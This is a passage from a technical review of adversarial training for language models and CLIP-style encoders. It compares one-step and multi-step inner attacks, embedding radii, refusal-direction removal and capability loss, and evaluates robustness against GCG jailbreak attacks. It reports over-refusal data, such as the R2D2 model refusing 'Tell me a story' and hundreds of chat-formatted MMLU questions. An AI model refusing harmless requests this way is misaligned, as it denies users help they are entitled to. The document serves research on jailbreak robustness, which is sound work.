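Nearly all the robustness comes from the attack, and a one-step attack provides at least as much as a ten-step one. The two differ by only four requests, which is not evidence that one step is better. By the paper's count of passes, one-step training needs a quarter of the compute that ten-step training does.

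This is the most direct evidence on the number of inner-attack steps in language model training, but it is limited. Xhonneux and colleagues call it preliminary, and they tested the one-step model only with GCG. GCG relies on gradients, so it could miss the kind of masking that one-step training produced in image classifiers. An attack that uses only the model's replies would be a useful second test.

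The same paper contradicts itself on the effect of the radius ε. Its main text reports that a larger ε made Gemma more robust and less capable, but its appendix reports the opposite for the same experiment. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, but the stated p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models.

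Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, approach the radius mathematically. They study a simplified transformer that reads N worked examples of a regression problem, of which an attacker can alter M by up to ρ each. After training with an embedding radius of ε, its worst-case error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4} + \text{constant}$$

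where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε lowers the bound, which suggests why training on altered embeddings can protect against altered inputs. But this is only an upper bound, and the σᵢ belong to the trained matrix, so they may change with ε too. In their experiments on real language models, Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 throughout, so those results don't test the prediction.

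A larger attack can also prevent training from working. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent attacks while training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. When they attacked an earlier layer, they had to reduce the attack's radius because the model otherwise failed to unlearn.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) trains a model while randomly removing its refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that is closely tied to refusing. This method uses no gradient search, so its strength depends on how often the direction is removed. Infrequent removal taught the model too little robustness, while frequent removal made it refuse too many harmless requests.

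### Ordinary ability and harmless requests

A model that refuses every request defeats any attack that seeks a harmful answer, however strong, so only harmless requests can reveal that it refuses too much. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which also removes refusal directions during training, names indiscriminate refusal as a risk and adds a loss term to preserve ordinary behaviour.

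Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful training data. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but accepted "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse requests because of their grammatical form. Most models trained on continuous attacks answered at least 90%, but the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini answered 65%, down from 97.5% before that training.

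Standard benchmarks can hide the problem because they usually leave out the chat format people use with these models. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in that format, the R2D2 model refused 308. A model of the same family trained on embedding attacks refused 217, so the continuous method has the problem too. None of their other models refused more than 20.

Fu and Wang measured the quality of six models' ordinary answers before and after CAT. A win rate of 50% means a judge model rates the answers as equal to a fixed reference model's.

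| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after CAT | GCG success before | GCG success after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 84.6% | 12.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 74.6% | 7.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 71.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 18.0% |

Every model became more robust and gave worse answers, with Mistral losing 75 points. The paper's own method adds a penalty that evens out the singular values. It raised the win rate to 65.1% for Vicuna and 29.1% for Mistral, but the other four models had lower win rates than with CAT. The method also gives the adversarial loss a smaller weight, so the penalty may not account for all of the gains.

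Latent training did less damage in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. Llama 3 still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The two papers' tests covered different abilities and used different data, so they don't show that latent attacks are less damaging than embedding attacks.

### Whether catastrophic overfitting occurs

No published report seems to show these models undergoing the catastrophic overfitting that Pan and others studied in small image classifiers. This is weak evidence that they are immune, because few researchers have tried the conditions that cause it. Image encoders usually train with two to ten steps at radii of 4/255 or less, where even small classifiers seldom collapse. CAPO's training lasts only 360 weight updates, whereas the collapse that Teymourian and colleagues recorded on CIFAR-10 came after about 3,800 batches, so a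 longer one-step run might collapse. FARE training is long enough, at about 20,000 updates, but it uses ten steps.

Ordinary overfitting does occur. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) warns that adversarial fine-tuning can damage CLIP's ability to generalise, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a response to this problem in TeCoA. For example, the clean accuracy of the ten-step TeCoA model trained at 2/255 rose from 74.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet, the training dataset, but fell by an average of 13 points on the 13 other datasets. This differs from a catastrophic collapse because the damage appears in clean accuracy on other data and the model keeps much of its robustness.

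Published claims of robustness for large models have repeatedly proved too optimistic under stronger adaptive tests. A language model trained with one-step attacks therefore needs both the usual multi-step checks during training and a final test that uses text found by search, a gradient-free attack and a few hundred harmless requests.
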